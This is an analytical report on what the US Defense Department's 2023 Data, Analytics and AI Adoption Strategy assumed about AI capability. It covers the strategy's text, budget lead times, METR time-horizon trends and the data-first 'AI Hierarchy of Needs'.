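# What the Pentagon's 2023 Data, Analytics and AI Adoption Strategy Assumed About AI Capability

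## What the strategy is, and how a plan can assume something about AI

The US Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) is a 26-page plan for expanding the use of data tools, analytics and artificial intelligence (AI) across its military and civilian organizations. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, unveiled it on 2 November 2023. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which Craig Martell led, wrote it to replace the department's 2018 AI strategy and 2020 data strategy.

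The strategy imposes few firm requirements. Each component of the department (the military services, the combatant commands, the defense agencies) had 60 days to name an office responsible for carrying it out. The CDAO committed to reviewing progress every year and developing performance indicators later. The strategy includes no budget figures, no list of systems to buy, and no year by which AI should be able to do any particular thing.

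Anyone who plans for a technology assumes something about what it will be able to do. In 2023, informed people disagreed widely about AI. Some expected better software for jobs the military already did, and others expected machines that would soon match skilled people at most work. The strategy does not state which view it relies on, so a reader has to infer how capable it assumed AI would become and how soon.

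### The two strategies it replaced

The department published only a summary of its 2018 AI strategy, on 12 February 2019 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019). It wanted to use AI for key missions, build a shared base of data and tools, train a workforce, involve companies and universities, and lead in military ethics and AI safety. It gave the job to a new body, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). AI was to "empower, not replace, those who serve," and the summary's examples were modest: analyzing imagery, predicting when F-35 parts would fail, and taking over repetitive office work.

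In that summary, the Department of Defense (2018) defined AI as "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence," with examples running from recognizing patterns to taking action. The definition applies to individual tasks and sets no level of capability, so a program that spots trucks in drone footage meets it, and so would a machine that could do a staff officer's whole job. The summary was more definite elsewhere. It predicted that AI would free people for "higher-level reasoning and judgment," areas where it said the human role "is critical." It also promised attention to "near- and long-term AI safety" and mentioned a research campaign meant to turn computers from specialized tools into partners in solving problems.

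The 2020 Data Strategy was 11 pages long and, according to Nextgov's *DOD Unveils First Enterprisewide Data Strategy* (2020), the first to cover the whole department. The Department of Defense's *Executive Summary* told leaders to "treat data as a weapon system." The strategy's seven goals, abbreviated VAULTIS, were to make data visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure. The strategy called AI "a long-term data competency" that rests on training datasets, which are labeled examples that engineers use to build a model. It predicted that these datasets and the resulting models would become the department's most valuable digital assets. This fairly described how most military AI worked in 2020, when a team that wanted a model for a task usually had to collect and label data for it.

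The CDAO inherited both documents. Hicks (2023), in *Statement by Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen H. Hicks Marking One Year*, recalled that the department had set up the office the previous summer by bringing together four organizations. These included the JAIC and the chief data officer's staff, which partly explains why a single strategy replaced two.

### What the 2023 text contains

The drafters named their aim "decision advantage," by which they meant, roughly, leaders and commanders who decide faster and better than an opponent. They broke it into five outcomes:

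- awareness and understanding of the battlespace
- adaptive planning and use of forces
- fast, precise and resilient kill chains (a kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it)
- resilient sustainment, which covers supply and upkeep
- efficient business operations

The strategy sets six goals for achieving those outcomes. The department was to improve its data management; deliver capabilities for business and joint warfighting; strengthen governance while removing policy barriers; invest in separately run infrastructure that can be connected; deepen its ties with industry, universities and allies; and expand its digital workforce. These goals support what the strategy calls the AI Hierarchy of Needs, a pyramid with quality data at its base. The strategy's "agile approach to adoption" means fielding early versions and improving them in short cycles.

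The new strategy's largest change from 2018 was to let designated officials in commands and agencies buy AI software themselves. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Struggles to Exploit Advances in AI* explains that they could do so as long as they followed safety and ethical guidelines then being prepared. This arrangement suits a world where each job has its own AI tool, but it would not stop a command from buying one general model.

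The strategy does not define AI in its running text, though it describes "Responsible AI" at some length as the department's approach to designing and using AI under its ethical principles. The phrase "foundational models," which a reader today might take to mean systems like ChatGPT, appears in a description of analytics that help leaders understand their own domain.

The 2023 strategy's lack of a definition of AI may mean little. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) notes that almost all academic studies acknowledge that no definition is commonly accepted. Congress had also already supplied one in section 238(g) of a defense authorization act, so the drafters may have seen no need for another. That definition combines five formulations, and Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* judges it broad enough to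 cover nearly any intelligent system. Without its own definition, the 2023 text sets no upper or lower limit on what counts as AI, and it also lacks the 2018 sentence that reserved higher-level reasoning for people.

The 2023 strategy was still listed as guidance after the officials who issued it had left. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink signed the Department of the Air Force's *DAF Data Strategy* after the Pentagon had begun calling itself the Department of War. The *DAF Data Strategy* lists the 2023 document alongside a 2026 data strategy that was then pending.

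### The date on the cover

Pentagon reviewers cleared the strategy for open publication on 27 June 2023, according to the stamp on its cover. The department released it 128 days later. The gap for the 2020 Data Strategy was eight days, from the reviewers' stamp on 30 September to the announcement, which Edwards (2020) dates to 8 October.

The review rules suggest that the strategy reflects what its drafters knew in June rather than November. The Department of Defense's *Security and Policy Review of DoD Information for Public Release* (2014) allows an office to submit only the "full and final text," and requires the office to coordinate it internally first so that it reflects the organization's policy position. Much of the writing must therefore predate the stamp. The department's guidance to authors adds that reviewers normally want a cleared text back only if someone has made substantive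 changes that alter or supplement its meaning. If the CDAO had rewritten the AI passages over the summer, one would expect a second review and probably a later date on the cover. But this is only the normal practice, so the stamp cannot rule out later edits.

The strategy's contents are also consistent with a June date. The only 2023 document it cites is the *DoD Records Strategy*, which Hicks circulated on 10 May. It does not mention Task Force Lima, the group on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) that Hicks created on 10 August.

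The main evidence to the contrary is Hicks's statement to reporters at the launch that the strategy included updates to account for recent advances, including generative AI, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon redefines its overarching plan to accelerate data and AI adoption* (2023). Yet the strategy's running text never uses the terms "generative AI" or "large language model." She may have been referring to the passages on commercial models, which the department could test, accredit and then customize for its own use. DefenseScoop also reports that officials had planned to publish the strategy by the end of the summer, but the delay doesn't show that they rewrote it.

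### AI in the middle of 2023

The drafters could have known about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and GPT-4, a stronger model released in March 2023, fifteen weeks before the clearance. Both are based on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and can then do many language tasks on instruction. In the memo that set up Task Force Lima, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Hicks credited such models with "a level of detail and apparent coherence" that had previously required a human author. GPT-4 could summarize reports, translate, write short programs and do well on many exams meant for people. It also produced false facts and nonexistent sources in the same fluent prose as true ones, made mistakes in arithmetic and long chains of reasoning,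 and could not be relied on to finish a job that took several days. In November 2023 Hicks still judged most commercial systems built on LLMs not "technically mature enough" to meet the department's ethical principles, according to AFCEA, an association for defense electronics and communications.

GPT-4's breadth matters most here. One model could do many kinds of work that it hadn't been specifically built for, which was new, even if it did much of that work less well than a skilled person. The drafters had good opportunity to notice this, since Hicks said the department began experimenting with generative AI before ChatGPT came out (ExecutiveGov, 2023). Lack of time therefore explains what the strategy leaves out better than ignorance does. Fifteen weeks is not long for a text that several offices have to agree on.

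### Two readings, and what would count for each

On the enabling-tool reading, the strategy assumed that AI would help people do existing missions and tasks better or faster. It also assumed that people would keep making the decisions, that gains would be gradual, and that the hard part would be preparing the organization.

Alternatively, the strategy may leave room for general capability. Here that means a single AI system that can do a wide range of tasks at or above skilled human level, without being built for each one, and that arrives soon enough to upset the plan. The strategy could leave room for such a system without expecting it, because a drafter who thought it unlikely could still have written rules that would work if it arrived.

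| Where to look | Favors the enabling-tool reading | Favors room for general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Existing missions, done faster, with people deciding | Whole jobs handed to AI, or work that no unit does today |
| Pace | Steady improvement through use and feedback | Warnings of abrupt jumps, with a procedure for responding to one |
| Workforce | Training for the present division of labor | Roles or staff numbers that change if AI takes over the work |
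| Testing | Checks that a product does its stated job | Checks for abilities nobody asked for, or for loss of control |
| Review | A fixed yearly cycle | A trigger that reopens the plan when AI passes some level |

Both readings can be true of different parts of the strategy. Pages on data may assume ordinary analytics, while a page on risk allows for surprises. Flexibility is harder to judge. A department that can adopt new software every month is prepared for a familiar kind of change, but it might cope badly if the software began to do the work of the people who choose, test and supervise it. General openness to change is therefore only partial evidence for the second reading.

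### How an assumption shows

Loosely speaking, a plan assumes something when its instructions make sense only if that thing is true, or when its writers evidently believed it.

Sometimes a plan states its assumption about AI directly, as in the 2018 remark about higher-level reasoning. The 2023 strategy also forecasts that data and AI tools will spread through the department's systems until they are "nearly ubiquitous." That forecast is about use and is compatible with almost any view of AI's ability, since a tool can become ubiquitous without becoming more intelligent, as spreadsheets did.

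A plan can also assume something about AI through what it measures and how it organizes work. The only assessment questions printed in the strategy are about data, covering seven dimensions of quality, such as accuracy and timeliness, and the seven VAULTIS attributes. None is about what a model can do. The strategy also calls the scarcity of experts who can customize AI systems "a limiting factor," and for that reason proposes centralizing some AI development platforms. Centralizing them makes sense if each use of AI needs specialist tailoring, but less sense if a general system arrives nearly ready for use. This inference has limits, because a general system would still need security work and testing before it connected to a classified network.

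Omission is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, because drafters may expect something and still not mention it. Suppose the drafters never mention general capability. Their silence should shift the odds that they did not expect it soon by a ratio, which is the chance of silence if they did not expect it divided by the chance of silence if they did. As an illustration, if drafters without the expectation would stay silent 95 percent of the time and drafters with it 80 percent, the ratio is about 1.2, and the silence is very weak evidence. If drafters with the expectation would stay silent only 20 percent of the time, the ratio is nearly 5.

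The first pair of numbers is closer to the truth for an adoption plan. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023), Martell explained at the launch that technologies will change "next week, next year, next decade," so his office had described how to strengthen the organization "rather than identify a handful of AI-enabled warfighting capabilities." That approach is compatible with expecting general capability by 2027 or never expecting it. The strategy is also a public, coordinated document. Such documents tend to omit contested forecasts, and the department had not published its full 2018 strategy, so it may have recorded its views on advanced AI elsewhere.

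An omission is stronger evidence of what the strategy assumed when the missing belief would have changed an instruction. The best example is the workforce goal, where the strategy proposes to retrain service members and civilians as data architects, data stewards and user experience designers. Anyone who expected AI to do much of that work within a few years had a practical reason to say so there, or at least to hedge, and the strategy does neither.

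## What the text says AI will do, and how it plans for change

The strategy's passages on what AI is for closely fit the reading of AI as an enabling tool. Its passages on change are harder to classify. The strategy anticipates surprises but plans for them with a way of working instead of a forecast, so how well it prepares for change depends largely on which surprises that way of working can handle.

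### Help for people who decide

The 2023 Data, Analytics and AI Adoption Strategy consistently presents AI as an aid to human decision-making. It states on page 3 that the latest advances "enable leaders to make better decisions faster, from the boardroom to the battlefield," and that wider adoption will harness "the decision-making power of our people." Hicks's foreword on page 2 is about equipping people with tools. Only one sentence, on page 5, deals directly with people and machines as partners, and it gives the expectation that "humans and machines will work together" as a reason to design software around its users. The strategy does not assign any military decision to an AI system.

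The *Data, Analytics and AI Adoption Strategy* says on page 5 that investments will address problems identified in the 2022 National Defense Strategy and "fill validated gaps" in what the forces can do. In Pentagon usage, a capability gap is something the forces need to do and can't do well enough, and it becomes validated when the officials who review military requirements accept it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes a decision system, separate from budgeting and purchasing, for turning such gaps into requirements. A program therefore starts from a need that somebody has already written down, so a new AI system that could do something useful that nobody had thought to ask for would have no validated gap to fill.

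The five outcomes that make up decision advantage are also existing military functions. Armies in the Second World War already performed all of them, from understanding the battlefield to keeping units supplied. The Adoption Strategy adds that success in war depends on "hundreds, or thousands, of decisions" by staff and program offices far from the front. This implies that AI is useful because it slightly improves many small decisions. A general system could do that too, but it might also make some of those decisions itself or remove the need for them. The Strategy discusses neither possibility.

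The strategy leaves some room for work that no unit does today. It mentions "novel operational concepts" (page 2) and calls for units to experiment with early software, partly to find new uses for it (page 5). But neither passage requires AI to be especially capable, since a new way of combining drone footage with maps would count.

On page 9, the strategy gives the example of a user who asks for an advanced decision support model with "recurring excursion capability." In military analysis, an excursion is a rerun of a model with some assumption changed, so this user wants to ask what-if questions repeatedly. A logistics planner might want to see what happens to fuel supplies if one port closes, and then if two do. The strategy suggests that such a user could first field a simpler analytics dashboard to understand the current situation and work out better questions.

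That advice makes sense if someone has to build the advanced model slowly, for this one user and from the user's own data. The dashboard is ready sooner, exposes errors in the records, and may save the planner from paying for a model built for the wrong question. But if a general system can write and run the what-if model in an afternoon, the advice is weaker, because the planner could skip the dashboard or ask for both at once. This single example is limited evidence, though, and the strategy uses it to show how to get "tangible, near-term results." A planner with bad fuel records would also get bad answers from a general system.

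### What a word search finds

A search of the running text, footnotes, captions and appendix gives these results:

| Term | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| "generative" | Nowhere |
| "large language model" | Nowhere |
| "general intelligence" | Nowhere |
| "machine learning," "neural network," "algorithm" | Nowhere |
| "autonomous" | Nowhere |
| "autonomy" | Once, in a footnote on page 3, in the title of a 2022 technology roadmap |
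| "foundational models" | Once, on page 7, for models that support analytics |
| "automated" | Three times: records (page 9), computing infrastructure (page 10), collection of performance data (page 15) |

The search does not cover the artwork of the three figures. Nextgov's *DOD's new AI and data strategy aims to scale adoption* (2023) lists the tiers of the pyramid in the second figure as data quality, governance, analytics and metrics, assurance, and responsible AI, which include none of the missing terms. The captions and nearby text describe the other two figures as a feedback cycle and a chart for deciding when organizations should share computing services, so neither is likely to mention language models.

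The strategy pairs "foundational models" with "visualizations," so the term refers to ordinary analytic models, such as those that estimate how a repair backlog affects the number of aircraft ready to fly. Researchers use the near-identical term "foundation models" for large general models such as GPT-4, but the strategy uses "foundational" freely elsewhere, for data management on page 8 and for the two earlier strategies on page 3.

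The strategy barely mentions autonomy. The Pentagon governs autonomous weapons through a separate directive, which it had reissued in January 2023, so it had little reason to cover the subject again.

The strategy doesn't mention language models, but this is weak evidence about what its drafters expected of generative AI. They never use the term "machine learning" either, though it was the technique behind nearly all the AI that the military was then adopting, and they use "train" and "training" only for people. They wrote for managers and described AI almost entirely from the outside, so they were never likely to name one family of machine-learning models. Still, the omission fits awkwardly with Hicks's statement that the strategy covered generative AI.

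The uses of "automated" are better evidence, because they describe work that machines should take over. That work consists of handling records, reporting on the state of computer systems, giving users access to data, applying some technology policies, and gathering performance figures. All of this is clerical or technical upkeep that doesn't require the judgment of a skilled analyst or officer.

### The passages that leave room

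The best evidence for the other reading is a sentence on page 16, under the heading of risk management. The Data, Analytics and AI Adoption Strategy says there that "the nonlinear evolution of these technologies" and how widely the Department of Defense and its competitors will adopt them present strategists with "unique foresight challenges, especially for resource planning."

"Nonlinear" means that change does not come at a steady rate. It can describe a sudden leap, a steady acceleration or a stall, and AI research had stalled more than once before. The sentence is therefore compatible with a belief that GPT-4 marked the start of a plateau, but it is hard to reconcile with an assumption of smooth, gradual progress. It also fits awkwardly with page 4, where the department is to seize the opportunities that come from "iterative technology advancements," because an iterative advance is the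 next version of something one already has. Technology can advance in both ways at different times, but the strategy doesn't say which is more likely for AI.

Other passages look at first like predictions of much more powerful AI and turn out to be about something else:

- Page 10 predicts that demand for computing power "will grow exponentially as adoption scales." The cause is the number of users and projects. The drafters make no prediction about the size or ability of the models.
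- On page 16 the drafters credit the nearly ubiquitous use they expect to training and "user-friendly interfaces," which would help a new payroll program just as much.
- Page 6 promises to manage risks "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment." In context, "these risks" are the technical vulnerabilities that come with wider use of the technology. The drafters were writing about security, and one has to stretch the sentence to make it a general policy on how to deal with surprising progress.

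That broader reading may be fair, because the same attitude runs through the whole document. But only the sentence about nonlinear evolution is plainly about how the technology itself will change. The strategy responds administratively, by telling components to find funding methods and assessment tools that give leaders "maximum flexibility" to deliver software in repeated releases.

The dangers listed on page 16 are also fairly conventional: theft of US technology, threats to privacy and civil liberties, and the copying of unintended bias. The strategy doesn't mention abilities that emerge unplanned. It does commit the department to AI that is "governable," one of the department's five ethical principles for AI, which requires that people be able to detect unintended behavior in a deployed system and switch the system off. This would matter a great deal with a highly capable system, and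 it is probably the closest the strategy comes to a safeguard against one.

### The agile approach, step by step

"Agile" began as a movement among software developers who were tired of specifying a whole program in advance and delivering it years later. They preferred to release something small, watch people use it, and improve it. The strategy calls for the department to work this way with AI, and on page 5 it compares the shift to trading a heavy armored force for a more maneuverable one. Suppose, for example, that an Army supply command wants software that predicts which truck parts will run short.

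The command first decides where to get the software, following an order of preference that the strategy calls "adopt-buy-create" (pages 11 and 12). It starts by looking for a tool that another part of the department already sponsors. If it finds none, it describes its problem to vendors and invites them to solve it under a contract that avoids dependence on a single supplier. It builds its own software only when the mission is specific to defense and no existing or commercial product will do, as with real-time software inside custom military hardware. A parts forecaster would almost certainly be adopted or bought.

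Next the command puts a minimum viable product into use. This is the smallest version that does something useful, perhaps a forecast for one type of truck at one depot. The strategy calls for such trials "in operational environments," meaning with real units at work (p. 5). It also says designers should learn early about local limits, such as a poor network connection in the field (p. 9).

Feedback then passes among developers, users, subject matter experts, and specialists in test and evaluation (p. 6). A mechanic reports that the forecast ignores cold weather. A tester finds that it fails when a depot's records arrive late. The developers fix both problems and release a new version. The strategy expects deployment speed to be measured in "hours or days, not months or years" (p. 6), which is believable for an update to software the department has already bought and cleared, but much less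 so for a first purchase. The Continuous Authorization to Operate, mentioned on page 10, makes fast updates possible by letting a team that monitors its own security keep its approval from one release to the next.

The strategy promises the forecaster a clear path to long-term support and wide use if it does well in rigorous testing (p. 9). The results of the CDAO's yearly review go to a council of senior officials from across the department (p. 15).

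The adopt-buy-create order of preference rests on a small assumption that AI tools age slowly. If they do, adopting existing tools before buying new ones saves money. But if commercial models improve severalfold each year, a command that adopts a two-year-old tool may get much less than it could have bought. The strategy partly makes up for this on page 12, where it calls for vendors to compete on "model performance" and favors applications that connect through standard interfaces. A department that followed this advice could replace one company's model with a better one without rebuilding everything around it. This may be the strategy's most useful provision if AI improves very quickly, and following it doesn't require predicting whether AI will.

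### Short cycles without a forecast

Forecasts about technology are often wrong, and a plan that depends on a wrong one can do more harm than a plan with no forecast. A list written in June 2023 of what AI would do by 2026 would probably have been wrong in many places, and offices would have spent money following it anyway. A team that releases software every few days doesn't need such a list, because it can try a better model in the next cycle and loses little if progress stalls. Martell made roughly this case at the launch, saying "What wins today might not win tomorrow," according to a report that Joint Base San Antonio carried.

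But a team learns from feedback only about software it has already fielded. Mechanics in the supply command can report that the forecast is wrong, but they are unlikely to report that a commercial system released last month could run the whole supply desk, because they have never used it. None of the four groups in the feedback loop is responsible for tracking what the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable general models) are about to release.

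Some decisions also take much longer to carry out than a software cycle. An organization needs years to retrain staff, build data centers, or settle who is responsible for a decision that a machine made, so it will be late if it starts only when the software arrives.

The strategy contains none of the ordinary planning tools for this problem. It has no scenario that pairs a development, such as a commercial model doing a planning staff's routine work unaided, with the department's response. It sets no capability trigger, a test result that would reopen the plan immediately instead of at the next yearly review. It also reserves no money, staff or computing power for such a development.

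The strategy does promise "expanded implementation guidance" and further appendices on page 15, and either could have contained triggers. Its call for flexible funding on page 16 also partly serves the purpose of a reserve, provided that components find flexible money.

Which side is right depends on how AI changes. If it improves in modest steps that users notice, the agile method works well and a forecast adds little. If one new model can take over work from several offices at once, the slow decisions matter most, and faster software releases barely speed them up. The strategy's remark about nonlinear evolution seems to allow for big jumps, but its instructions are much better suited to small ones.

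### Triggers in the rules for buying software

The Pentagon's purchasing rules offer a partial check on this, because they already included an agile route for software, the Software Acquisition Pathway, introduced in 2020. The pathway uses minimum viable products, frequent releases and continuous authorization. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the pathway and its related guidance gave a program office enough information to buy AI.

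They used two hypothetical programs. One is an AI system that combines camera images, radar and intelligence reports on intercepted signals, and recommends targets to a human operator. The other is conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. They followed both through the pathway's planning phase and judged whether the guidance was explicit, partial or absent on five concerns: data, testing, cybersecurity, upkeep over the system's life, and human oversight.

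The guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner. For the targeting system, it was explicit only on testing, and only because the CDAO had issued extra guidance on testing AI. Lugo and Davis rated the guidance on the other four concerns as partial. The strategy was one of the documents they consulted on data. They found it gave useful general direction but left each program to set its own standards for labeling data and recording where the data came from.

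Lugo and Davis's finding on upkeep is the most relevant to how the strategy plans for change. A model's performance can decline as conditions in the field diverge from those in its training data, which engineers call drift. The guidance required monitoring but did not specify how much decline should prompt retraining, or when a changed model needs a new authorization. Lugo and Davis warn that an office might treat a major change of model as an ordinary software update and skip the necessary checks.

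Drift in one model is a much smaller change than the arrival of a general system that can do many jobs. If the rules still lacked a clear trigger for drift, the agile method alone had evidently not produced the kind of trigger needed for the larger change. This evidence is limited because one analyst made all the ratings, both programs were fictional, and the study stopped at the planning phase. Lugo and Davis also caution that their results may not apply to simpler office tools, such as the department's later generative AI platform, GenAI.mil. And because the study examined the rules, it doesn't show what the strategy's drafters believed.

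### Budgets made two years ahead

Budgeting is the clearest case of a slow decision, and the strategy itself singles out resource planning. The Pentagon allocates money through a process called Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE), which dates to 1961. A cycle typically begins more than two years before the year the department spends the money, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials first issue guidance on priorities. Each component then draws up a five-year funding plan and turns its first year into a detailed budget. The budget usually goes to the White House in December and to Congress in February.

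Fiscal year 2026 began on 1 October 2025, so planning for it would normally have started before October 2023, at least a month before Hicks unveiled the strategy. The first budget that officials could have planned from the start using the published strategy was for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. To act sooner, they could revise a budget in its later stages, move some money between accounts during the year, or ask Congress for more. A new program or data center usually has to go through these budget steps, but a software update may not.

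Congress had already set up a commission to examine the process. The Commission on PPBE Reform's *Final Report* (2024) drew on more than 400 interviews and found that the budgeting and execution stages lack "the agility required to adopt technological advances at the speed of relevance." The strategy had used the phrase "the speed of relevance" to describe how fast the Pentagon wanted to adopt new technology. The commission also noted that when Congress passes a budget late, the temporary funding laws that fill the gap generally forbid new projects. In January 2025 the Pentagon's *DOD PPBE Reform Implementation Plan* set out 26 reforms, with goals to be met by 2028, five years after the strategy.

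In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure that gives a rough idea of how much AI can change while a budget is in preparation. METR gives models a large set of tasks that people have also done, and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes people, not the model.

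If the time horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* days. METR first estimated the doubling time at about seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, gives four months. The table uses 207 days for the slower rate.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year, the gap between reviews of the strategy | Growth in two years, the approximate budget lead time |
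|---|---|---|
| 207 days | About 3.4-fold | About 11-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold |

Suppose planning begins when the best model can handle tasks that take a skilled person five minutes, such as looking up a rule and applying it to a simple case. Two years later, it can handle tasks of almost an hour at the slower rate, which might include drafting a short memo from several documents, and tasks of more than five hours at the faster rate. An office that budgeted for the five-minute assistant would have planned for the wrong product at either rate, and might also have planned for the wrong number of people at the faster one.

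Nobody could have made this calculation from METR's data when reviewers cleared the strategy in June 2023, because the measure didn't exist yet. The drafters can't be faulted for leaving it out, but they did know the length of their own budget cycle and could see how quickly GPT-4 had followed ChatGPT.

### How far to trust the task-length measure

The exact horizons are less certain than the rate at which they grow. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as the task's exact length. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for failed attempts, tasks that few people tried, and tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. Over two years, though, a 10 percent error in the doubling time could put the 11-fold growth anywhere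 from 9-fold to 15-fold, and the 64-fold growth anywhere from 44-fold to about 100-fold.

The horizons themselves moved much more. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The five-hour horizon in the example could then be a little over two hours, or about twelve. The doubling time itself could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which the reanalysis could not test.

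A larger problem for military planning is that the measure works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, and developers can train models hardest on exactly those tasks. METR's own staff acknowledge the difficulty in the full title of a November 2026 paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." Newsroom America describes two of the tests of judgment that METR added. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

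Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing the trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. He concludes that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long a real research task a model can manage. In OpenAI's data, the length of task that models completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. That is a short period, but the point about real work is serious for the Pentagon, because much of what headquarters staff do can't be checked against a known correct answer, and a tool that succeeds half of the time is of little use for choosing a target or routing ammunition.

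So the growth figures in the table are probably too high for most military work, and nobody has measured the figures for that work. But even if AI's usefulness to a planning staff only tripled between the first budget guidance and the first dollar spent, a component that had planned around 2023's software would have too little computing power, or contracts for a product it no longer wanted. The strategy told components to fund AI flexibly, but Congress controls many of the rules that make defense money inflexible, and a Pentagon strategy cannot change them.

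## The claim that AI needs good data first

The Department of Defense put improving its data first among the strategy's goals, on the ground that "all analytic and AI capabilities require trusted, high-quality data to support decision makers." The department budgets two years ahead, so it can't know which AI it will buy, but it can start fixing its data immediately. The AI Hierarchy of Needs is a diagram of the claim that AI needs good data, which is the closest the strategy comes to a theory of how AI works. If that claim is true mainly of models that an organization trains on its own records, the strategy probably assumed AI of that kind. But if it is true of every kind of AI, the hierarchy reveals little about how capable the strategy assumed AI would become.

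### The pyramid and its supports

Quality data is the base of the strategy's pyramid. For an Army supply command that wants to forecast shortages of truck parts, this means correct, current records of what it holds, what it has ordered and what has broken.

Analytics and metrics form the middle layer. For example, the supply command might have a dashboard of each depot's repair times, showing that one depot takes twice as long as the others.

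At the top is Responsible AI, the layer to which the shortage forecast itself would belong.

Data governance supports the lower layers of the pyramid by defining who is responsible for a dataset, which standards it follows and who may see it. Assurance supports the top layer through testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Roughly, verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does the job its users need. Enablers such as digital talent management surround the pyramid.

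The strategy assigns data work to the people closest to the data rather than having one central team manage everything. The office that produces a dataset treats it as a product and maintains it for users elsewhere. For example, a depot that logs truck repairs would own the repair data and have to describe it well enough for a planner in another command to use it. The strategy acknowledges on page 8 that this will not make the department less complex, but says it should improve quality, reduce duplication and lower storage costs.

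### What counts as good data

An appendix to the strategy defines data quality along seven dimensions. It gives sample questions for assessing each one and illustrates them with examples about truck parts.

| Dimension | Meaning | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Values match the truth | A record lists a working fuel pump as failed |
| Completeness | The expected information is present | The mileage field is blank |
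| Conformity | The data follow agreed formats and rules | A clerk typed a date as free text |
| Consistency | A value looks the same wherever it appears | Two depots use different names for one pump |
| Uniqueness | Each event has one record | The same repair appears twice |
| Integrity | The data's origin and history are known | Nobody can tell who changed an entry |
| Timeliness | Data become available soon after the event | A repair shows up a month late |

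The VAULTIS goals, which the department kept from 2020, are mostly about whether people can use the data. A planner must be able to find out that the repair log exists (visible), retrieve it (accessible), learn what its fields mean (understandable) and connect it to the purchasing records (linked). The planner also needs reason to rely on it (trustworthy), definitions that other systems share (interoperable), and protection against theft and tampering (secure). According to the appendix, poor data undermines the VAULTIS goals, and even excellent data is of limited value if nobody can find or connect it.

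The appendix sets no minimum standard for data quality. Quality depends on users' needs, so each component writes its own metrics and judges whether an error is "tolerable for the specified purpose." That is sensible for an organization that keeps both payroll files and radar tracks, but it means a component can't look up when its data is good enough for AI. The 2023 strategy also told components that plans based on the 2020 strategy were "still sound," so it did not treat developments in AI since 2020 as a reason to start again on data.

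Officials were fairly confident that the data would improve. According to AFCEA's *Data Remains Key to Military Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the department was counting on its VAULTIS orders, data scientists at every combatant command, and a new cloud computing contract.

### Where the pyramid came from

Monica Rogati, a data scientist who advised companies on AI, drew the best-known earlier version in 2017 for her essay "The AI Hierarchy of Needs," first published on the technology site HackerNoon. She borrowed the form from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who ranked human needs from food and shelter up to self-fulfillment, and acknowledged that others had made the comparison before her.

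Rogati was writing for companies that wanted AI before they could do basic data science. They first had to collect data, then move and store it reliably, then explore and clean it. After that they could define metrics, label examples for training, and run experiments with simple algorithms, and only then move on to AI.

She advised companies to build all the layers for one small product and then widen it, rather than spend a year building the lower layers for everything. She also thought that tools might some day cope with dirty data on their own, and recommended a solid foundation until then. Her order therefore depended partly on the tools available in 2017.

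The strategy calls its pyramid the "DoD AI Hierarchy of Needs" and doesn't credit Rogati in its text, footnotes or captions. The name, shape and argument are so close to hers that the strategy probably drew on her work, though it may have done so indirectly, since other data scientists had published similar pyramids. Martell had led machine learning teams at LinkedIn, Dropbox and Lyft, where he could easily have come across the idea.

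He made this argument before the strategy existed. On 13 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he told a conference in San Antonio that the CDAO had expected to produce modeling tools for the rest of government but now meant to get the data right and add a strong layer of analytics. According to Defense News, he was convinced that most people who ask for AI want "a really good dashboard that just tells them where their stuff is."

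By 9 March 2023, five days before the release of GPT-4, he had a hierarchy to show Congress. The transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Defense in a Digital Era* (2024), allows a comparison with the versions on either side of it:

| | Rogati, 2017 | Martell, March 2023 | The strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | AI | "AI scaffolding," the services and infrastructure around a model | Responsible AI |
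| Middle | Storage, cleaning, metrics and labels, simple experiments | Quality data, then analytics and metrics | Analytics and metrics |
| Base | Data collection | Talent, culture and leadership | Quality data |

In March, the strategy's AI Hierarchy of Needs had people and culture at its base. By the time the strategy was cleared in June, they had moved to the area around the hierarchy, and data was at the bottom.

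Martell also gave the reasoning behind the pyramid in his testimony. He explained scaffolding with the example of a model that detects something on a battlefield. He said the department's experts should be the ones "saying this is A, this is B," because they know what the objects are, and that the department should own the resulting labels instead of leaving the labeling to industry. When Representative Matt Gaetz asked whether China was ahead in AI, Martell replied that most algorithms were "commoditized" and open to anyone. He thought China was putting its effort into data and computing power, and that the United States already had the computing power.

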